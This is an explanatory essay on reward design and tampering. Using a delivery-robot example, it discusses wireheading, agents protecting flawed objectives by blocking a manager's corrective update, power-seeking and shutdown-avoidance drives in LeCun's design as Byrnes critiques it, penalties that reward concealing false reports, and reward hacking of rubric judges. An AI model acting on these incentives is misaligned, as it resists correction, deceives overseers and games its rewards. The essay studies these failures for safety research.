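A planner can avoid the counter problem by applying its current objective to the predicted state of the world instead of the counter's predicted reading. A robot that alters its counter and stops work delivers no parcels, never gets stranded and never recharges at Low, so its plan scores 0. Working without altering the counter scores 47.9.

Hibbard proposed this in general form under the name *model-based utility functions*. The agent first learns a world model from its actions and observations. It then scores a history h of actions and observations by

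u(h) = Σ P(z | h) × u(h, z)

Here z is a possible history of the world's hidden states, and P(z | h) is its probability according to the model. The designer defines u(h, z) in terms of things in the world, such as parcels, so the agent needs accurate observations to get a high score.

In one of his examples, the agent has to predict a switch that changes at random every four steps. An agent that watches the switch can be certain on three steps out of four and guess on the other, averaging 0.875. If it overrides its sensor, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone.

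The benefit depends on the agent still having something to learn. Hibbard points out that in a completely predictable world, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing by continuing to observe. His argument also rests on two small examples and doesn't cover a general class of agents. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that scoring states of the world is no guarantee, because some objectives directly favour self-delusion. A high number on the counter is also a state of the world, so an objective that mentions the counter brings the problem back. (Hibbard answered that his functions differed in spirit from those analysed there.)

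The planner also has to predict the deception. When the robot considers holding up the photograph, a good world model predicts that there will be a photograph and no parcels, so the plan scores badly. But if somebody else puts the photograph there, the robot may well count the parcels as delivered.

### Rewriting the objective, or refusing to

A robot with access to its own software can change its objective. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) uses three types of value function to show that whether the robot gains by doing so depends on how it scores its future. Suppose the robot at High can spend one step rewriting its objective so that every step, including this one, earns 12 points. It would then have no reason to work and would stop.

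| Type | Objective used to score later steps | Behaviour predicted for later steps | Score for rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | Stops work | 120 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Works as before | 43.1 |
| Realistic | The present one | Stops work | 0 |

Doing the task without rewriting the objective scores 47.9, so only the hedonistic robot rewrites its objective. The ignorant robot leaves its objective alone only because rewriting it wastes a step. It would score the same change as harmless if the change were a side effect of a useful action.

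The realistic robot protects its objective. Hibbard proved a related result for agents that judge every change to themselves by their current objective and make a change only if it brings a strict gain. These agents keep their objective, provided that nothing in the environment can read or alter their program.

A robot that protects its objective also protects the mistakes in it. Suppose the stated objective omits the penalty for strandings and the manager plans to add it tonight. Under the present objective, constant delivery from High is worth 78.7 points, while the robot's behaviour after the correction is worth 47.9. A realistic robot would therefore gain up to 30.8 points by blocking the update. Everitt and colleagues also count blocking an update as tampering.

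An ignorant robot has no such reason, because it predicts the same behaviour with or without the update. The designer must find another way to protect the objective from accidental changes. A robot that is uncertain about the objective might accept the update as information, but it defers only as long as it expects to learn from the manager.

Everitt and colleagues analysed these incentives with diagrams in which arrows show what can affect what. The robot can gain reward by tampering with something only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. Removing every such chain removes the incentive, however capable the robot becomes. They present design principles that do this for both kinds of tampering. The guarantee holds only if the diagram is right, so it can fail if the diagram omits a route for tampering, such as a forgotten maintenance port.

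### When the world model changes its concepts

An agent can score a predicted world only if its world model contains the things its objective refers to. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, points out that an agent may replace its model with a better one in which its objective is no longer well defined. He calls this an *ontological crisis*, and the agent has to resolve it before it can plan towards the objective.

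Suppose the delivery robot's old world model has a single event called "stranded", which happens on three deliveries in ten at Low. A better model splits this into two events. On one delivery in ten, the battery goes flat and an employee has to fetch the robot. On two in ten, the robot abandons the parcel and returns slowly to the dock by itself. The old model grouped them together because both ended with an undelivered parcel and a full battery.

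The objective subtracts 20 points for "stranded", a word the new model doesn't contain. If both events count as stranded, a delivery at Low carries an average penalty of 6 points, and the robot should recharge. If only the first counts, the average is 2 points, and the robot should deliver. The new model predicts better than the old one, but its predictions don't show which reading the manager intended. She set the penalty at 20 because of the inconvenience to employees, which suggests that only the first event counts, but the objective doesn't include that reason.

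Hibbard's agents start with a specification, such as a person's name and photographs, and look for a matching structure in the model they learn. Hibbard acknowledged that the match may fail, or change as the model develops. The agent in Trinh and Nguyen's tests is an extreme case, because its network doesn't represent coins and so has no structure that could match an objective about them.

Some newer models may make the match easier. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) reports a theorem by David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero about a joint-embedding model called LeJEPA. Under certain conditions, the model recovers the true variables behind its observations, such as an object's position and velocity, up to a rotation. Engineers could then compute each variable as a weighted sum of the model's numbers and refit the weights after retraining. The conditions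 include a bell-shaped distribution for the true variables and training data that cover all directions about equally.

Klindt and colleagues tested this with pictures of a simulated arm with two joints. With even exploration, the model's representation accounted for about 95% of the variation in the true joint angles. With data from a policy pursuing a goal, it never accounted for more than 50%. A working robot collects mostly goal-directed data, so continuing to learn on the job could make its concepts harder to find.

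Daniel Dewey suggested in 2011 that designers shouldn't commit the agent to one objective at all. As Hibbard describes the proposal, the agent has a pool of possible utility functions and gives each a probability that depends on what it has observed. It scores an outcome by the weighted average

score = Σ P(U | observations) × U(outcome)

For the robot, one function would count both events as strandings and the other would count only the first event. If the function that counts both has probability q, the average penalty for a delivery at Low is 2 + 4q points. Recharging is better when this average exceeds 4.35 points, so the robot recharges if q is above 0.59. A complaint from the manager about an abandoned parcel would raise q, and the robot could change its behaviour without anyone rewriting the objective.

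Dewey's proposal gives the agent a principled way to handle an ambiguous word, but someone still has to supply the pool of candidate utility functions and decide what counts as evidence. The agent may also influence that evidence. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that bias the evidence towards utility functions that are easier to satisfy. The robot could do this by asking the manager about abandoned parcels only on days when they caused no trouble.

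### LeCun's case for fixed drives

To prevent drift, LeCun's 2022 design keeps the basic drives in a fixed intrinsic cost module. The essay *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, by Byrnes (2023), quotes his argument that the module must be closed to learning and to outside modification, because otherwise the machine's behaviour could collapse or drift towards something bad. The module could include costs for damage and low battery, and social drives such as finding people's company rewarding and their pain unpleasant.

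LeCun also relies on planning. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, reported in The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he asked how anyone could ensure that a system acts safely if it can't predict the consequences of its own actions. In an interview in 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, he explains that the machine would treat its safety limits as hard constraints and discard every plan that breaks one. LeCun thinks this design would make it impossible for the machine to break its constraints, whereas training a language model only makes bad behaviour less likely. He concedes that the cost function could be wrong or the world model inaccurate, but says that engineers can find and fix such faults.

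LeCun doesn't regard the recent incidents with AI agents as evidence against this view. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him as saying that the agents did what people had asked and that their sandboxes, the restricted environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026) reports that he said in Seoul that checking safety constraints before each action would not be simple to build, but that engineering could solve the problem. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that he also argued that AI develops gradually in many fields, so a machine able to dominate humanity won't suddenly appear.

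The sandbox explanation is plausible but incomplete. If the agents did what people had asked, the request failed to rule out breaking into another company, and a better sandbox doesn't fix the request. "By construction" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. The planner discards only the plans it *predicts* will break a constraint, so a dangerous plan passes if the world model gives it no chance of causing harm.

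### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes accepts that LeCun's architecture might lead to machines that people can control, but he objects that nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost module.

Some of the suggested drives make control harder. A robot that is penalized for low battery, and whose world model is good enough to predict that people might not recharge it, has a reason to secure its own power supply. Pain and curiosity create similar reasons. Curiosity may be essential for learning, and removing all three drives wouldn't be enough, because many useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, also give a machine reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

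The social drives are supposed to counteract this, but LeCun describes them in only a few phrases. Byrnes therefore tries to fill in the details himself:

1. People watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?" and "Is a human in pain right now?"
2. Engineers train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings.
3. They freeze the network and put it in the cost module.

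The frozen network now has to score situations unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to predict those scores for plans unlike any the robot has tried. Both will make errors, and the planner will favor plans that those errors overrate. This is model exploitation again, but here the errors are in the values themselves.

Freezing the network that scores outcomes prevents drift, but it also preserves the network's errors. Byrnes gives two examples. A machine whose network scores films of happy people highly might edit the films until odd textures produce extremely high scores. Or it might strap people into beds and drug them until they praise it continually. The network could give this scene top marks because the people would seem joyful, grateful and free of pain.

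He doesn't claim that the task is impossible, since most people have some innate kindness and some mechanism in the brain must produce it. But he objects to treating the problem as one detail among many in a plan for machines as intelligent as people, and argues that work on such machines should stop until someone solves it.

In a later essay, *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The reward function can respond only to lies that somebody detects, so the two penalties are the same, even though only the first sounds sensible. Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 points for reporting a delivery and loses 20 if the manager discovers that the report was false. If she discovers 60% of false reports, the robot loses an average of 2 points per false report. If it hides the undelivered parcels and she discovers only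 40%, it gains an average of 2, so the penalty encourages concealment as well as honesty.

Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He proposes a research field to fill this gap, partly by studying how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce compassion. He acknowledges that a suitable reward function may not exist.

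### A defence of LeCun's design

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes's 2023 essay, proposes adding a module called the *Altruism Controller* to LeCun's whole design, which it calls H-JEPA. The module records how much the social drives and the self-interested ones usually contribute to a plan's score. The normal balance depends on the situation. Saving power might dominate the choice of an arm movement, while people's satisfaction should dominate the plan for a whole day. If self-interest suddenly contributes far more than usual, or the situation is completely new, the module makes the machine reconsider at a higher level or reconfigures the part that proposes plans.

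This could catch a robot that starts to plan its days around its own battery. It would be less likely to catch the plan involving drugged patients, because that plan scores extremely well on the *social* drives. Only the check for unfamiliar situations might stop it. The essay also suggests separate critics for ethics, psychology and other disciplines. A commenter objects, as Byrnes originally did, that he has no idea what code would correspond to that.

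According to the defence, neither this approach nor training on human feedback offers a guarantee. A machine able to tamper with itself could also alter both the Altruism Controller and the supposedly immutable cost module, a problem acknowledged in the defence as unsolved. The module is "immutable" only in the sense that training doesn't change it, and preventing a capable machine from changing the file is a security problem.

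### What would settle the dispute

LeCun and Byrnes both expect the most capable future machines to plan with learned world models and to differ substantially from today's language models. They also think the cost or reward function largely determines how such a machine behaves, and accept that designers can get it wrong. They disagree about whether engineers can find and repair the errors through ordinary testing before a machine does serious damage.

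Engineers could test this in a simulated building with a frozen social cost. They would let the planner search for good plans, have people judge the results independently, and repair every fault they found. Then they would move the machine to new buildings and let it search harder. If the share of plans that score well but that people judge bad kept falling, even with more search, LeCun would have good evidence that the faults are ordinary engineering problems. If each repair just led the planner to a different error, or more search brought the bad plans back, the evidence would favour Byrnes.

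Smaller experiments give each of them some support. On the Wall task, longer searches exploited the world model, as Byrnes would predict, and the round-trip check prevented many of the failures, which fits LeCun's confidence in engineering. But those planners only had to reach a position in a simulated room, which is easy to measure. A harder test would require a cost module that scores how people are doing, and Byrnes says LeCun's 2022 paper doesn't specify one in enough detail to build.

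## Finding which part caused bad behaviour

LeCun expects engineers to repair a faulty cost function or an inaccurate world model once the machine misbehaves. But they first have to work out which part is at fault, and they often can't tell from the behaviour.

Suppose the manager reports that the delivery robot keeps delivering when its battery is Low, and that employees keep having to rescue it. Any one of these four faults, in an otherwise correct controller, would explain this:

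| Fault | Score for delivering at Low | Score for recharging at Low |
|---|---|---|
| The objective has no penalty for stranding | 46.5 | 42.1 |
| The world model puts the chance of stranding at 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 45.4 | 42.1 |
| The critic rates High at 45 and Low at 43, a gap of only 2 | 40.2 | 39.5 |
| The planner looks one step ahead with no terminal value | 1 | −1 |

With each fault, the robot also delivers at High, so its policy is the same whichever fault it has. An engineer with only a log of its movements couldn't identify the fault, however long the log was. Even the predicted reward for one delivery at Low can be the same. It is 7 points if the designer left out the penalty (0.7 × 10) and 7 if the model underestimates the risk (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20).

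Researchers who learn rewards from people have the same difficulty. They usually train a policy on the learned reward and watch how the policy behaves. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that this can't distinguish a bad reward from a training process that failed to optimise a good one.

### Replacing one part at a time

An engineer can separate the four faults by replacing one part with something more reliable and seeing whether the robot starts to recharge at Low:

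| Cause | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Value gap below 3.17 | Replace the critic's values with values from a very long search | Retrain the critic |
| One-step horizon with no terminal value | Plan ten steps ahead | Keep the longer horizon, or add a terminal value |
| Stranding probability learned as 0.1 | Keep the ten-step horizon and replace the model with a true simulator | Collect more deliveries at Low and refit the model |
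| No stranding cost | Ask the manager to rank outcomes, and compare her ranking with the objective's | Add the penalty and recalculate the values |

The engineer should test the critic first, with the horizon still at one step, because a longer horizon also compensates for the bad critic. When the engineer then tests the horizon, the new one has to be long enough. A three-step planner with no terminal value still delivers at Low, so an engineer who stopped there would wrongly rule out the horizon as the cause.

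The engineer should keep the longer horizon while testing the world model, because the critic may have learned from the faulty model. A critic trained on simulated trips with a stranding probability of 0.1 would rate High at 75.2 and Low at 72.5, a gap of only 2.8. If the engineer then switched to a true simulator but still planned one step ahead, delivering would score 67.0 and recharging 66.7. The robot would keep delivering, and the model would appear not to be the cause. An old critic can also hide the effect of correcting the objective.

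Few buildings have a true simulator, but games do. In Gao, Zhang and colleagues' household tests, replacing the learned world model with a copy of the game raised success by 4 percentage points, which is roughly what the model's errors cost. For the delivery robot, the engineer can compare the model's predictions with real trips. In 20 deliveries at Low, five or more strandings would happen only 4% of the time if the true probability were 0.1, but 76% of the time if it were 0.3. (The round-trip check can also catch some bad predictions without a simulator.)

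To test the objective, the engineer could show the manager two records of 100 steps, one with 77 parcels and 23 strandings and the other with 50 parcels and no strandings, and ask which she prefers. Without a stranding penalty, the records score 770 and 450, so the objective is wrong if she prefers the second. With the 20-point penalty per stranding, they score 310 and 450, which would match that preference.

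The person ranking the outcomes has to see everything that matters. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of the researchers rated videos of simulated robots. Their ratings of task completion agreed well with the benchmark's scores for simple arm tasks (a correlation of 0.78) but poorly for humanoid robots (0.26). One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. A video doesn't show force, so the person ranking the outcomes needs the measurements too.

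When another network supplies the reward, engineers can replace that network. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a stronger panel of judges to recheck criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied by a language model. With a weak training judge on medical questions, the panel judged about 39% of these criteria unmet early in training and about 64% by the end. The training score therefore rose partly because the model was exploiting the training judge's mistakes.

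If no single replacement helps, the robot may have two faults, and the engineer has to replace parts in pairs.

### Checking an objective before training

Engineers can find many faults in an objective without training anything on it. The easiest method is to take two outcomes that people have no trouble ranking and calculate the objective's score for each.

In one such pair for the delivery robot, both outcomes start at Low and end at High, but in one the robot gets stranded and an employee recharges it, while in the other it drives to the dock. Without the penalty, getting stranded scores 0 and driving to the dock scores −1, so the objective ranks the worse outcome higher. Knox and colleagues recommend a similar test for loopholes, which involves taking a recorded run that contains bad behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and seeing which version scores higher.

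They applied eight checks to published rewards for self-driving cars, and studied ten of the 19 papers closely:

| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a style of driving instead of for outcomes | 13 of 19 papers |
| Preference order | Outcomes ranked differently from how people rank them | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | A crash rate that people wouldn't accept | All 9 |
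| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that raises the score | One mild case |
| Missing considerations | Outcomes that the reward ignores | All 10 |
| Redundancy | The same outcome counted twice, such as repair costs and crash damage | No count given |
| Trial and error | Rewards adjusted until the learner behaved well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | No stated discount factor, step length or ending condition | 9 of 10 papers |

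The preference check compared a car that never leaves its parking space with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine reward functions for which this could be calculated scored the crash higher, usually a sign that the reward for partial progress outweighed the collision penalty.

The risk check uses the odds of crashing at which driving and staying parked have the same average score. Knox and colleagues converted these odds into a distance driven per crash. Suppose a successful trip scores 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. The two options then tie at five successful trips per crash. If each trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is 55 km per crash (five full trips plus half of one), and driving scores higher than parking if the car covers more than that.

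Even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed a crash rate 2,000 times as high as the estimated rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply, but that doesn't explain the results for the other eight.

A large crash penalty can teach a car that has just started learning never to move, and some designers might keep the penalty low for that reason. Knox and colleagues say designers can instead start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The final objective then doesn't need a low penalty to allow for early crashes.

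The check for missing considerations is more subjective because there is no agreed, complete list of what matters in driving. Knox, Allievi and Banzhaf (2023) judged that all ten rewards left out at least one item on a list that included fuel, obeying the law and passengers' experience.

Designers can also write bad behaviour by hand and check how much reward it earns. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* did this after nine trained humanoids got at least 75% of the available reward for walking or crawling, but moved in ways raters judged unnatural. The training method might have caused the odd movements, so the researchers wrote two simple programs, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained humanoids. Much of the problem therefore lies in the reward, although the benchmark's designers may not have cared about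 natural movement.

Rules that a program can check need testing too. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) recommends checking an untrained agent's past actions against the rules to find legitimate actions that the rules refuse. In its tests on travel, banking and office tasks, 71 successful training runs appeared to break a rule, but in 26 of them the program had applied a faulty rule exactly as written and refused a legitimate action.

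### Measuring the difference between objectives

Comparing a few outcomes can reveal a fault but doesn't measure how far apart two objectives are. Gleave and colleagues devised a distance called *EPIC* for this. It first adjusts both reward functions to remove any potential-based shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, and converts it to a distance from 0 to 1:

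distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Shaping the delivery robot's rewards with potentials of 10 for High and 0 for Low changes most of the numbers, but the distance between the shaped and original rewards is 0. This is correct because both sets of rewards have the same best policy. Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance limits the loss from optimising one reward when people intended the other, even in an environment that works differently. This guarantee holds only if the collection covers the transitions that the resulting policies would make.

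They showed why coverage matters with a deliberately bad reward called Mirage. In a maze, it matched the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it was higher than at the goal. When the transitions came from random movement, Mirage was closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.017) than a learned reward that worked well (0.036). When they mixed in an expert's movements, which got past the maze's wall, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397 and the learned reward's fell to 0.026. Policies trained on Mirage got a true return of −30.4, compared with −5.5 for the learned reward.

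EPIC needs the true reward for comparison, and designers seldom have it. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, uses a person's rankings instead. If there are no ties, it is

coefficient = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

A value of 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement. For the delivery robot without a stranding penalty, the coefficient over its four possible policies, starting from Low, is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. This is fairly high even though the one reversed pair, constant delivery and the correct policy, is the only pair that matters here. Designers should therefore check which pairs disagree as well as the coefficient.

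In one study, 11 practitioners picked the better of two rewards 65% of the time from the formulas alone and 93% of the time when they could also see the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. In a follow-up, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*) had 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Landers trained with those weights reached the pad 63% of the time when people had used the coefficient and 20% when they had not. With only five or six people in each group, the size of that gain is very uncertain. Tuning was still slow, as people adjusted the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

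People can also rank outcomes that have never happened. In the method from *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026), language models first choose measurable features, such as the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of a lockdown. A program then invents pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features, and choices between them determine how much weight each feature gets. In three simulated tasks, the resulting rewards matched the true rankings better than rewards a language model wrote directly. Giving the language model an extremely detailed description of the true reward often produced no better results than giving it no description. But a program or a language model made the choices in these tests, so it isn't clear how well people would do. The choices also can't correct for a feature that is missing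 from the list.

### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Most designers write a reward, train a machine, watch it and adjust the reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues tested how well this works. They asked 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning to design a reward for a small grid world. The agent had to stay fed for as much of the time as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty.

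To judge the rewards separately from the learning algorithms, the researchers replaced the learner with value iteration, Bellman's successive approximation. In a world this small, value iteration comes very close to the best policy for any reward, so any bad behaviour must come from the reward. By this test, 53% of participants had written a reward that failed in at least one layout of the grid.

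The usual mistake was to rate how good each situation was and forget that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, since that is better than being both hungry and thirsty. The best policy was then to stand at the water and drink forever, much as the delivery robot stays at its charger when the bonus for recharging is too large.

Designers can also fit a reward too closely to one algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions with two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.8, and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real task. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Doing better with just one algorithm is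 a fairly loose criterion, but the low correlation supports the same conclusion. An engineer who changes the learning algorithm should test the reward again.

### When the parts share one network

In a language-model agent that runs on a single network, an engineer has no separate world model or critic to replace.

The engineer can still edit the text. If the agent wrote that a delivery at Low has a one-in-ten chance of stranding the robot, the engineer can change this to three in ten and let the agent continue. If the agent now recharges, the prediction was probably at fault. If it still delivers, the result is ambiguous, because the agent's choice may not depend on what it wrote.

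In robots with a separate world model and critic, the two often share an encoder. If the encoder leaves out the battery level, both the predictions and the values will be wrong, and replacing either the world model or the critic won't help. An engineer can test the world model by encoding the real images that followed an action and giving the result to the critic. If the scores are still wrong, the engineer can train a new critic on the same encoder. If that fails despite plenty of data, the encoder probably leaves out information the critic needs. Sharing an encoder also makes repairs harder, because retraining it to improve the predictions can change the critic's values.

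Outsiders often can't test the objective. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, reports that developers typically release an agent without a version of its reward that others can run.

### Situations the tests didn't cover

A controller can pass every one of these tests and still fail when conditions change. Suppose the designer sets the stranding penalty at 15 points instead of 20. The robot recharges at Low, and its objective ranks the two records in the same order as the manager does. Then a better battery lowers the chance of stranding to 0.25. The robot should still recharge, as it would with a penalty of 20, but it starts delivering because the penalty is only 15.

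In Booth and colleagues' study, 25 of the 30 rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners. Designers who tested only the first layout would have missed 11 rewards that failed in the second.

More optimisation can also take a machine outside the tested range, even if its surroundings stay the same. *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and Abate, 2024) proves that a low enough test error guarantees a small loss. But a reward model whose error looks low can produce a very bad policy, because optimising against it leads the machine into situations that were rare in the test data.

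Engineers can search for situations that expose faults in a reward, but these aren't always the ones that look difficult. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that proposes new driving environments for this purpose. In simulations, it helped designers find good rewards faster than picking environments at random or picking the hardest ones. A nearly empty road with two other vehicles exposed one faulty reward, which led the car to crash there.
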